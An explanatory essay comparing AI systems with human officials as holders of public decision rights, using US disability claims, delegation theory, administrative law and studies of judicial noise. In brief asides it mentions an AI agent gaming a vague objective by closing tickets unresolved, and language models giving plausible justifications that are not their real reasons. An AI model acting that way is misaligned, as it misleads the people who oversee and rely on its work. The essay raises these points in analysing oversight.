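# Delegating Public Decisions: AI Systems Compared with Human Officials and Institutions

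## What is a decision right, and who can hold one?

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a type of question with effect on others. The power to grant a benefit and the power to award a contract are separate decision rights. Governments settle enormous numbers of questions about individual people, such as who receives a pension or a permit, who owes a fine, and whose tax return needs further review. For most of the history of the modern state, human officials in agencies and courts did this work. From the 1960s onwards, computers took over parts of it, at first by storing records and printing letters, later by applying rules that programmers had written out in full, and more recently through statistical models and language models (AI that reads and writes text). Some of these changes moved a decision right. A society can give each decision right to an AI system, to a human official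 or institution, or to neither, and it can choose differently for different rights.

### One claim, four possible holders

More than eight million Americans rely on Social Security disability insurance, according to *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026), a letter from the Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that runs the program. Suppose a warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies. A field office checks the application and sends it to a state office, where a human caseworker, called an examiner, reads the medical file, which can exceed 1,000 pages, and allows or denies the claim. In this version, the examiner holds the decision right. SSA receives about 2.2 million such claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), written by a task force of disability and technology experts.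 A worker whose claim is denied can ask the state office to reconsider, and can then appeal to an administrative law judge, who is a federal official.

A program that runs on fixed rules could decide some disability claims. SSA's Listing of Impairments describes conditions severe enough to rule out gainful work whatever the person's age, education or experience, and a program could match test results against a listing and allow the clear cases. Examiners use the listings only to allow claims, and when a claimant doesn't meet one, they go on to further steps. The program would be little help with a 58-year-old worker whose spine condition falls just short of the listing and who has only ever lifted boxes, because that case calls for a judgement about what work the person could still do.

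A predictive model, by contrast, finds patterns in past cases and gives each new case a score. SSA has run one for years, called Quick Disability Determinations. As SSA (2024) describes it, the model uses application forms from millions of earlier applicants to pick out claims where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to get, so that staff can take those first. The model does not approve claims itself. If it were given the whole decision, every claim above some score would be allowed and the rest refused, and the warehouse worker's outcome would depend on how closely the claim resembled other people's past claims.

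The fourth holder is a language-model agent, software that uses a language model to work through a task in steps and operate tools such as databases and email. It could read the whole file, request a missing scan from the hospital, weigh one doctor's letter against another's and write a decision with reasons. This version is hypothetical. When the task force consulted SSA, the agency listed help with writing decisions only as a possible future use of generative AI.

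In the United States, human examiners and judges decide disability claims with help from software. The predictive model sorts the queue. A tool called IMAGEN, which combines language processing with prediction, highlights the key medical evidence for some state examiners. If the case reaches a judge, another tool, Insight, checks the draft opinion for weaknesses and inconsistencies. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a further project that is meant to give adjudicators feedback while they work.

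Official labels do little to distinguish these tools. SSA's web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* applies the term "super intelligence" to technology the agency has used for more than 20 years, which must include software much older than today's language models. "AI system" is almost as loose. Here it means any software that makes or recommends decisions, so it matters in each case whether that software is a set of fixed rules, a predictive model or a language-model agent.

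### Delegation and discretion

None of these holders owns the right outright. Congress created the disability programme and put SSA in charge of it, and the Social Security Act directs SSA to have state offices make the first determination. Each of these steps is a delegation: one party gives a decision right to another while keeping some power to instruct, check or withdraw it. The party that delegates is the principal, and the party that then decides on its behalf is the agent. SSA is both, an agent of Congress and a principal to the state offices. (The word is older than the software. A language-model agent is an agent in this sense only once somebody has given it something to decide.)

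How much control the principal keeps varies a lot, even when the delegates are human. SSA funds the state offices, issues policy guidance that examiners must follow and checks the quality of their work. It has much less control over its judges, because federal personnel law limits its ability to review their decisions. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that for many years some judges granted 10% of claims and others 90%. SSA has since narrowed the gap, partly by using data analytics, but has not closed it.

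This spread is possible because judges have discretion, or room to choose within the rules. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, draw on the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis's 1969 definition of discretion as a public officer's freedom to choose "among possible courses of action and inaction". State offices, for example, differ widely in how often they send claimants for an extra medical examination. An examiner who orders none is exercising discretion through inaction, and that choice may cause the claim to fail, even though the rules don't list it as a decision.

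### Advising, deciding, reviewing and setting the rules

Power over a disability claim can be divided into four parts, and a society can delegate one and keep the others. Advising means supplying evidence or a recommendation that the decider may reject. Deciding means fixing an outcome that stands unless another party intervenes. Reviewing means examining that outcome, with the power to change it. Setting the rules includes defining what counts as a disability. Goldsmith and Yang describe a pure case of advice in Valencia, where an algorithm warns civil servants of irregularities in public procurement and they are free to override it.

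In practice, it is hard to separate advising from deciding. The US government currently draws the line at whether an AI system's output is the "principal basis" for a decision, and requires extra safeguards only when it is. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, calls that definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In the same article, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, says that it "can be really hard to tell" and that it would be easier to ask whether the system plays any part in the decision. Friedler's test seems better for spotting delegations, because an official who accepts every recommendation may be the decider only in title. Evidence is needed to show whether human review adds any safety in such a case.

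Sorting a queue can have significant effects even when it is classed as advice. The Social Security Administration's (SSA) Quick Disability Determinations model does not decide who qualifies for benefits, but it influences who waits, and the wait for a first decision was 231 days in August 2024. SSA hired the research firm Abt Associates to look for bias in the model. Abt found that most fast-tracked cases were cancers and that Black and Hispanic people were under-represented among fast-tracked claimants, but it could not determine whether the model was biased.

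### From the caseworker's desk to the system designer's

Political scientists worried about delegation to front-line workers well before software was involved. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) used the term "street-level bureaucrat" for public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Lipsky argued that their decisions, and the routines they invent to cope with the workload, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". They are trained to respond to the individual, but their caseloads force them to process people in bulk, so they sort them into groups. Some find fair ways to do this, while others fall back on favouritism or stereotypes. One of Lipsky's examples is a prison guard who writes up an inmate for "silent insolence", meaning a dirty look. A legislature may therefore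 believe that it alone sets the rules when it has delegated much of that power to front-line workers.

Two decades later, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described how that discretion moved away from officials at the counter. Its main case is the Dutch student grants office. Officials there once guessed at the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for an education too. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, and each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice "they merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986,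 clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided; a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. They expected a system-level bureaucracy to come next, in which applicants enter their own data, nobody handles individual cases, and the staff build, link and maintain systems.

The Netherlands made a similar change to speeding fines in 1990. A camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computer sends out the fine. Under the old procedure, a prosecutor could reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this.

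Discretion remained in both cases, because statutes leave terms vague and somebody had to interpret them to write the code. The programmers of the student grants system, for instance, chose one reading of the travel expense rules and applied it to everyone until an administrative court rejected it. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts are the new equivalents of the street-level bureaucrat. A designer's misreading affects every applicant in the country, whereas a prejudiced caseworker harms only the people whose cases they handle. But because the misreading is in one place, a court can find it and strike it down.

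Bovens and Zouridis limit the pattern to large agencies that process cases under detailed law, ideally with an if/then structure, and leave open whether it applies to teaching, nursing and policing. Later research is mixed. Goldsmith and Yang find support, depending on the task, both for the view that digital tools shrink frontline discretion and for the view that they give officials better information for exercising it. They argue that AI redistributes discretion across an organisation. Newer kinds of software probably stretch the pattern further. The designer of a predictive model chooses which past cases it learns from and which score counts as high. The designer of a language-model agent writes instructions in ordinary language, and nobody may have chosen how the model will interpret them in a particular case.

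### What to compare, and with whom

Accuracy, meaning whether a decision matches what the law and the facts require, is an obvious criterion but is harder to measure than it looks. The National Academy of Social Insurance estimates that 48% of the initial denials that claimants appeal end in an award, which suggests many first-round mistakes, though new evidence may explain some of those awards. SSA's own checks of state offices generally find high accuracy, but they rely on the file the examiner assembled, so they cannot detect what the examiner failed to collect. Accuracy scores also describe only ordinary operation. Five further criteria cover what happens after a mistake, under pressure, or when the public changes its mind.

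- Accountability exists where an identifiable party must explain a decision to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Contestability is the claimant's side of this: whether the person affected can challenge the decision and get it changed.
- Corruptibility is how easily someone can bribe, deceive or order a decision-maker into breaking its duty in particular decisions.
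- Capture is lasting control of a decision-maker's aims or information by an interest that it should regulate or be independent of. A bribe buys one claim. A captured office can get a whole class of claims wrong without anyone taking money.
- Error correlation is the degree to which decision-makers, or successive stages of review, make the same mistakes on the same cases. If the examiner and the judge misread spinal scans in different ways, the warehouse worker has a chance on appeal. If both rely on the same faulty summary, the chance is much smaller.
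- Reversibility is how quickly, cheaply and fully a society can withdraw a delegation and correct the decisions already made under it.

On each of these, AI systems have to be compared with officials and institutions as they are. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai write that people forget, tire, look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and carry racial and gender biases, while groups drift into groupthink. An agency that rejects an AI system for being opaque or biased keeps a human process that may be both. The AI system should likewise be judged as the agency will actually buy it and overworked staff will actually use it, not as it performs in a vendor's demonstration. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) also want tests of language-model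 agents to allow comparison with existing human systems, and want operational staff to help design those tests.

A reasonable objection is that existing practice may be bad for reasons that money could fix. The task force blames SSA's delays largely on understaffing and staff turnover, and almost any software looks good compared with an understaffed office. Existing performance also changes over time. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026) reported that, according to SSA, pending disability claims fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000 about 20 months later. The comparison should therefore include a better-staffed office, but only where someone is willing to fund one.

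### What AI systems decide or prepare now

The fullest public count comes from the United States, where 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, five times the number for 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The count slightly overstates the growth. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects, and only about half of all entries were in use or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The count also leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community.

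Many of the entries are for routine office work, but others affect the public more directly. Brookings counts 170 uses in law enforcement at the Department of Justice and 86 at Homeland Security, 166 in health and medical services at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and 17 in service delivery and benefits processing at SSA. Agencies classed 445 uses, about one in eight, as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output serves as the principal basis for a consequential decision. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation were missing some of the information that agencies must publish about how they manage the risks.

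Public agencies use AI at different stages of a decision. Veterans Affairs uses it in the early stages of disability claims, and U.S. Medicine's *AI helps VA decrease claims backlogs GAO warns of unintended consequences* reports watchdogs' warning that common models may miss the nuance in a veteran's medical and service history. A federal programme introduced in January 2026 uses AI closer to the decision itself, to evaluate requests for certain procedures from patients on Medicare, the public health insurance for older and some disabled Americans (Hongo, 2026, *Medicare's AI Experiment*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the programme's current form, had to sue for information about it (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

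## When does handing over a decision make sense?

A legislature cannot decide millions of disability claims a year itself, so it has to delegate them. Economists and political scientists developed a theory of delegation with officials and agencies in mind. Much of it also applies to AI systems, but some of it works only if the agent is a person who wants a salary, a career or a good reputation.

### Why legislatures delegate

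The usual reasons for handing over a decision are expertise and workload. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare Congress to a firm that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Congress can write a detailed law, which takes time and knowledge that its 535 members are short of, or it can leave the details to an agency, which may then pull policy towards its own aims. Political scientists call this danger bureaucratic drift. Airline safety is easy to delegate because it is technical, nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, failures are easy to see, and politicians get little credit for a year without accidents. By contrast, Congress writes tax law itself, despite the work involved, because tax breaks for particular industries win valuable support.

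Critics of delegation, such as the legal scholar David Schoenbrod, argue that legislators pass hard choices to agencies so that voters cannot hold them responsible. Epstein and O'Halloran tested this claim on 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992. For each law, they took the share of provisions that gave the executive discretion, then reduced it according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as spending limits, public hearings and appeals. A law that delegated in half its provisions and contained seven of the 14 constraints would score 25%. The average score was 18%. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, and most of those dealt with tax, Social Security or wages, the very subjects that legislators trying to avoid blame should have wanted to delegate. Discretion was higher in complex policy areas, and about four points lower when the president's party did not control both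 chambers.

The index is crude because it gives every listed provision the same weight. Other tests have produced different results. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) cites a study of state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996 that found no link between divided government and delegation. Epstein and O'Halloran's data are enough to reject the idea that Congress gives power away wholesale, but Congress may still delegate in individual laws to avoid blame.

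A fourth reason to delegate is that a government may not trust itself to keep its promises. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977. Suppose a government promises low inflation, and workers and firms agree wages based on that promise. A burst of inflation would then make labour cheaper and raise employment for a while, so the government is tempted to break its word. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, and the country ends up with inflation and no extra jobs. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) describes Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 solution as an independent central banker who is averse to inflation and whom politicians cannot overrule afterwards. Economists call this credible commitment, and it works because the government gives up control.

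Alesina and Tabellini note that tax and spending suffer from similar problems, yet societies seem reluctant to delegate them. To explain which tasks suit politicians and which suit bureaucrats, they model the two as having different ambitions. A politician wants to do well enough to be re-elected, while a top bureaucrat wants to look as able as possible to peers and future employers. If nobody knows how able the office-holder is, a good result tells observers a lot about ability, so the bureaucrat works harder. The politician works less hard, because re-election now depends more on the luck of having talent. Bureaucrats therefore suit technical tasks in which ability counts for more than effort. The working-paper version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* adds that politicians do better when the public may change its mind or when a policy's losers need compensation, and worse when small, powerful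 interests have a lot at stake. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (2005), Alesina and Tabellini conclude that politicians do delegate some tasks, but generally not the ones society would choose, so what governments delegate today is a poor guide to what they should delegate.

The workload argument applies to AI systems almost unchanged, provided that checking the system takes less time than the system saves. The expertise argument applies where a system is more accurate than the people it would replace. The argument from career ambition fails, because software doesn't care about its reputation or choose how hard to work. Blame avoidance still gives ministers a reason to delegate, because they can blame software as readily as an agency, but it gives the public no reason to support the decision.

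Delegation to an AI system is harder to justify when its purpose is to commit a government to a policy. A program could set monetary policy by fixed rules, but whoever was able to edit it could still be tempted to change them. A law would have to put the code out of the government's reach, and the government would then struggle to correct the system if it turned out to be wrong. That is a lot of control to give up while the system's tendencies are still uncertain.

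### A model of the choice

*Delegation* (2013), a chapter of the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, explains that most formal work on delegation weighs the agent's better information against the risk that the agent's aims differ from those of whoever delegates the decision.

Suppose a council must set the weekly hours of home care for each disabled resident. The number of hours residents need has variance *s*. If the council keeps the decision, it knows only the average need, so it gives everyone that number of hours. Suppose also that the loss from a wrong decision is the square of the error, so an error of four hours is four times as bad as an error of two. The expected loss from keeping the decision is then *s*.

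An agent looks at each resident individually. Its decision equals the right number of hours, plus a steady bias *b* towards too many or too few, plus a random error *e* that averages zero and has variance *v*. The expected squared error from delegating is the average of (*b* + *e*)² = *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². The middle term averages zero and *e*² averages *v*, leaving *b*² + *v*. The council should delegate if *b*² + *v* is less than *s*.

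Take *s* = 9, which means that a typical resident's needs lie about three hours from the average.

| Who decides | Bias | Error variance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council (same hours for everyone) | – | – | 9 |
| Official | 2 | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| AI system, bias known | 1 | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| AI system, bias uncertain | average 1, variance 6 | 3 | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |

The official judges each case well but has a bias of two hours in one direction. The AI system makes larger random errors but is less biased. Both do better than the flat rule, and the AI system does slightly better than the official. In the last row, the council's best guess about the AI system's bias is still 1, but the council is unsure of it. The average of a squared number is the square of its average plus its variance, so the expected squared bias is 7 and the total loss is 10. The council should not delegate to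 that system. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which models people's decisions to delegate choices to generative AI, likewise includes the expected square of the AI's bias in the loss.

Whether delegation makes sense depends on the alternative as well as on the AI system. With these numbers, the system beats the flat rule if the variance of its bias is below 5, but it beats the official only if that variance is below 1. An agency that compares new software with doing nothing will therefore delegate too readily. The table also favors the official by treating the official's bias as known. Social Security judges differ widely in how many claims they grant, so a claimant who doesn't know which judge will hear the case faces an uncertain bias too. A fair calculation would add a variance to the official's row.

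Testing helps in the model by reducing uncertainty. If tests showed that the AI system's bias was exactly one hour in every case, a programmer could subtract the hour and the cost would fall to 3. This correction may not work on an official who wants residents to have more care, because the official can ask for more hours to offset it.

### When the principal doesn't know the bias

Classic delegation models assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call this assumption unrealistic for AI systems and treat both the agent's aims and its competence as uncertain. They distinguish universal delegation, in which the agent may settle any problem, from delegation of a particular kind of problem. They prove that universal delegation is rational only if the principal, on learning the agent's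 beliefs and aims, would come to rank the options as the agent does. This standard is close to perfect alignment, and few human agents would meet it either.

Narrower delegation requires much less, and their example is a bet on rain. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent will forecast either 60% or 40%, but the principal believes these forecasts are far too cautious, and that it always rains after a forecast of 60% and never after one of 40%. Whatever the price of the bet, the principal expects to do at least as well by letting the agent choose as by choosing alone. They can still disagree about a particular bet. If a ticket that pays $1 for rain costs 90 cents, an agent with a 60% forecast refuses it, while the principal, on hearing the forecast, would buy it. By the same logic, SSA could sensibly let a system allow claims that plainly meet a medical listing, but not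 let it decide the claim of the 58-year-old whose only work has been lifting boxes.

Herrmann and colleagues add a complication they call reach. A more capable agent has options the principal lacks, and so faces different problems. A language-model agent that can write to hospitals will have to make choices that a model for sorting claims never does, and its accuracy on the old caseload may be weak evidence of how well it will make them.

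Sometimes the principal cannot even estimate the variance of the agent's bias. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a company headquarters that knows a manager wants to expand the division but not how strongly. Headquarters best protects itself against the worst case by limiting the manager's discretion as though the bias were as large as it could be. The limits then also hold for every smaller bias, but they leave a well-meaning manager less discretion than would be useful. Offering agents different terms to tell good ones from bad does not always help. Tanner's *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (2018) studies a principal who controls discretion but cannot use pay, which is roughly the position of an agency with an AI system. Such a principal should give every agent the same discretion if large errors are sufficiently more harmful to it than small ones.

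### Keeping the agent in line

In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling identified three ongoing costs when shareholders (the principal) delegate decisions to managers (the agent): what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from what the principal would have chosen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which it treats as having no interests of their own and therefore no desire for leisure, perks or a bigger department. Their decisions still diverge from the principal's wishes, partly because nobody can write an objective down completely. An agent told to "resolve tickets quickly", for example, may close them unresolved. An agent may also act on information that the principal never saw and would have rejected. *Intelligent AI Delegation*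 (2026) is more cautious about whether AI agents have interests, stating that most present-day agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", a judgement that evidence of AI misbehaviour could overturn.

Pay and dismissal lose most of their effect when an AI system makes the decision. A bonus gives software no reason to take more care, and withdrawing a bad system stops its errors but does not deter the next system. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), which discusses the law of agency, also argues that conventional solutions, including incentive design and monitoring, have limits.

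Both tools still work on the people who build and use an AI system. An agency can withhold a firm's fee or discipline an official who signs the system's output without checking it. But *New development* (2026), an article on principal-agent problems when governments adopt AI agents, finds that gaps in information and mismatched goals can cause "delegation drift" in three relationships: between a user and an AI agent, between senior officials and the junior officials who use AI agents, and between a government and the private firm that builds them. A wrong refusal might result from the firm's choice of training data, a junior official's careless instruction or the model itself, and the senior official may see only the finished letter.

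According to what political scientists call the ally principle, a legislature choosing among equally able people should pick the one whose views are closest to its own. Jo shows why this can fail when an agency has both a boss and staff, and the boss must spend effort to overrule the staff. Suppose policies lie on a line, with the legislature's preferred policy at 0 and the staff's at 5, and the boss will tolerate a decision up to 2 away from the boss's own preference. If the boss agrees with the legislature, the staff choose 2, the furthest they can go without being overruled. If the boss prefers –2, the staff have to stop at 0, so the legislature does better with the boss who disagrees with it.

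Overruling an AI system's draft takes effort, so slightly wrong drafts will tend to stand even when an excellent official checks them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes a related point using economists' distinction between formal authority, which is the nominal right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative.

An agency can base much of its choice of an AI system on testing. Before a predictive model or a language-model agent handles any live cases, the agency can have it decide 50,000 old claims and then decide them again with the claimants' names changed, which it can't do with a job candidate. The results cover only the kinds of case in the test, and they go out of date when the vendor changes the model. Offices that use the same version can share one test and one repair, but they also share any fault that the test missed.

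Congress also steers agencies by procedure, deciding in advance whom they must consult and what they must consider. This may work better on software than on people. Engineers can build a case system that will not issue a denial until the file contains a medical report, whereas a tired or rushed official might skip that step. A written instruction to a language-model agent is less reliable, because the agent may misread it or fail to apply it.

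The remaining option is to monitor what the agent does. The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators inspect an agency's work themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for the people affected to complain. Epstein and O'Halloran explain that alarms take legislators little effort because interest groups follow agencies closely and readily report them. Alarms can work for AI systems too, since the public raises them. But disability claimants are less organised than airlines, and someone wrongly refused may never find out what went wrong. Switching to software helps patrols more. If an agency keeps full records and the exact version of the system, an auditor can rerun a decision with one fact changed, whereas an official who repeats a case may remember the first answer. Rerunning the decision shows which facts change the outcome,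 though it may not show why.

A lack of complaints or punishment is poor evidence that delegation is working, whether to an agency or an AI system. The political scientists Weingast and Moran noted that Congress rarely punishes agencies, which could be because agencies ignore Congress and get away with it or because they are too wary of Congress to defy it. Similarly, an AI system may draw no complaints because it works well or because nobody is checking it.

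### Lessons from administrative law

Courts and legislatures have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in how American law handles this supervision. Caputo writes about governing AI itself, such as whether an AI company should let a model decide where its safety testers look for dangers, but the legal doctrines were developed for ordinary agencies and apply more widely.

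Under the first of these doctrines, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo concludes that people should delegate to AI for specific, limited purposes and reserve some questions, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military, for humans or for AI under close human direction. In practice, Epstein and O'Halloran observe, Congress easily satisfies the "intelligible principle" requirement by telling an agency to be reasonable. An official can fill in such an instruction from experience of what the law is for, but with a language-model agent it does nothing to close the gap between the written objective and the intended one. Coglianese is more hopeful, suggesting that algorithms' mathematical properties may make them more faithful agents of democratic institutions, though perhaps less empathic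 ones. They may well be faithful to the objective as written, but that helps only if the objective is written well.

Agencies must also give their true reasons, not a justification invented afterwards. In "hard look" review, courts check whether an agency considered the whole record, even if they can't judge whether it reached the right answer. This is probably the most useful of the lessons, since a principal who can't observe an agent's bias can at least inspect how the agent reached a decision. Caputo thinks that monitoring a model's written reasoning, together with research into its internal workings, could eventually offer a better guarantee than courts get from human agencies. That depends on the written reasons being the real ones. Language models can produce a plausible justification for an answer they reached some other way. Officials can too, which is why courts insist on true reasons.

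Participation also has a more practical purpose, because the people affected by a rule often know things that the agency doesn't. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before they make it final. Caputo wants AI systems that make governance decisions to consider human input and respond to it in the same way. For a disability programme, this would matter most when people are setting the rules or writing the system's instructions, well before it handles individual claims.

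In Caputo's examples, a human has the final say on the biggest decisions. An AI system might work out the level of risk at which a company must run a full safety evaluation, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject that threshold. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and warns that the law is changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer because it decided that deference gave them too much autonomy.

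### How citizens react

Citizens are the last principals in the chain of delegation, and *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tests how they respond when the state delegates to AI. Wuttke and colleagues expect problems with assessability, dependency and contestability. Assessability is whether anyone can understand and evaluate the system's decisions. Dependency arises when a government lets its own expertise lapse and may be unable to take the decision back. In the home-care model, this raises *s*, so the AI system looks better and better by comparison without having improved. AI systems may also make decisions harder to contest. The paper predicts "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage wider use and hide these problems until they are serious.

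The researchers surveyed people in the United Kingdom through the online panel Prolific and analysed 1,198 responses. Each person read three short scenarios, about tax returns, welfare claims and risk assessment for bail. The researchers randomly varied whether a scenario described human officials, an AI system with its benefits, or an AI system with the same benefits plus one of three problems. Afterwards, people rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control, and said whether the state should use more or less AI.

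When people read only about the benefits of AI, average trust rose from 3.21 for the human version to 3.71. Their sense of losing control also rose, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding any of the problems raised the loss-of-control score much more, from 4.14 for the human version to between 5.36 and 5.43, a shift of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. Trust also fell below the human level, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about a problem then wanted less AI.

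The scenarios probably account for some of this. In the human version of the tax scenario, officials are slow and sometimes careless. In the AI version with a contestability problem, overworked staff approve the machine's assessments unread and the tax office becomes a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No scenario describes human officials who are equally bad, such as a prejudiced caseworker or an appeals office that never replies. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike vivid accounts of AI going wrong, but not whether they would prefer a human office that failed as badly. The rise in trust may likewise be a response to the faster refunds and lower costs promised in the AI version.

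Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the sample, though balanced by age, sex and political affiliation, was not random. People who have waited months for a disability decision might answer differently. A citizen's feeling of lost control also does not show whether the official or the AI system would have decided more claims correctly.

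## Who decides individual cases more accurately and consistently?

Decision-makers can be wrong because of bias or noise. Bias is error in one direction, such as a habit of awarding too little. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions that ought to match. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized the distinction in their book *Noise*. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, points out that they use "bias" in its statistical sense, not to mean discrimination.

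The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise* gives an example in which two people should each get five years in prison, but one judge gives three and another gives seven. The average sentence is right, but both sentences are wrong. Each judge is off by two years, so under the squared-error measure used in the home-care model, the average loss is 4, all of it noise. Suppose a program gives both people six years. It has a bias of one year and no noise, so the loss is 1. If it gives them both eight years, the loss is 9. The program is consistent in both cases, but it has a lower loss than the judges only if its bias is less than two years.

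Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms eliminate noise and can also reduce cognitive bias because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. In a 2023 interview with The Regulatory Review, *Using Algorithms in Governance*, Sunstein traces noise among judges to differences in level (one judge is stricter overall than another), pattern (one doubts claims of depression and another doubts claims of chronic pain) and mood. An algorithm has no moods and gives the same answer every time, though Sunstein accepts that it may still be biased or make big mistakes.

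The argument holds for fixed rules and most predictive models when the inputs are the same, but often they aren't. If one state disability office orders an extra medical examination and another doesn't, the same program could receive different files about the same injured back and decide them differently. Language models can also give different answers to an identical question.

### How far officials differ

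The best-known study of noise among officials is *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag. In Miami's immigration court, a Colombian asylum seeker had an 88% chance of success before one judge and a 5% chance before another. Comparing people of one nationality in one court rules out some innocent explanations for the gap, such as differences in where applicants came from or where their cases were heard.

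Asylum grant rates still vary widely between judges in the same city. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a nonprofit that collects government data, covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. In San Francisco, one judge granted 97.1% of claims and another 4.8%. In New York City, rates ranged from 92.4% to 2.6%. TRAC argued in an earlier report that differences in the merits of the claims could not explain such disparities. Raw rates somewhat overstate the inconsistency, however, because some judges hear more cases from particular countries, or more cases involving people who are in detention or have no lawyer.

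Gaps like these imply a minimum error rate, even if nobody knows which claims deserved to succeed. If two disability judges with similar caseloads grant 10% and 90% of claims, the spread that SSA tolerated for years, they must be wrong in at least 40% of cases on average, whatever the correct grant rate. If the correct rate were 50%, each judge would be wrong in at least 40% of cases. If it were 90%, the generous judge might make no mistakes, but the strict one would be wrong in at least 80%. For the two San Francisco judges, the minimum average is 46% if their caseloads were alike, while tossing a coin would average 50%. An AI system that replaced such a pair would have a low standard to beat, but these are extreme cases, and most judges' grant rates are much closer together.

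Noise can also fall without decisions getting better. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026. The government had replaced many of the judges, but denial rates also rose among those who stayed. Of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the start, by 33 percentage points on average. When judges deny nearly every case, their denial rates cannot differ much, but measures of consistency cannot show whether the old rate or the new one is biased.

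### Predictive models against judges and caseworkers

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is the classic comparison of an algorithm with officials. When police arrest someone, a judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg's team trained a model on records of more than 700,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model estimated the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, the risk New York law required judges to consider.

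The selective-labels problem made it hard to compare an algorithm's release decisions with a judge's. A defendant's behaviour on release can be observed only if a judge released that defendant. If the algorithm would free someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done, and the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records leave out. The same problem arises wherever a decision makes it hard to find out whether it was right. For example, a court that refuses an asylum claim rarely learns what happened to the claimant after deportation.

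Kleinberg's team got round this by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the people a lenient judge had released, had the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results. In their simulations, the algorithm could cut crime (which here includes missed court dates) by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about 42% without more crime. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, explains that the strictest judges were not strict only with the riskiest defendants, and could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. The post also describes a "current offense bias": judges put too much weight on the current charge, so they underestimate the risk posed by dangerous defendants who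 face minor charges.

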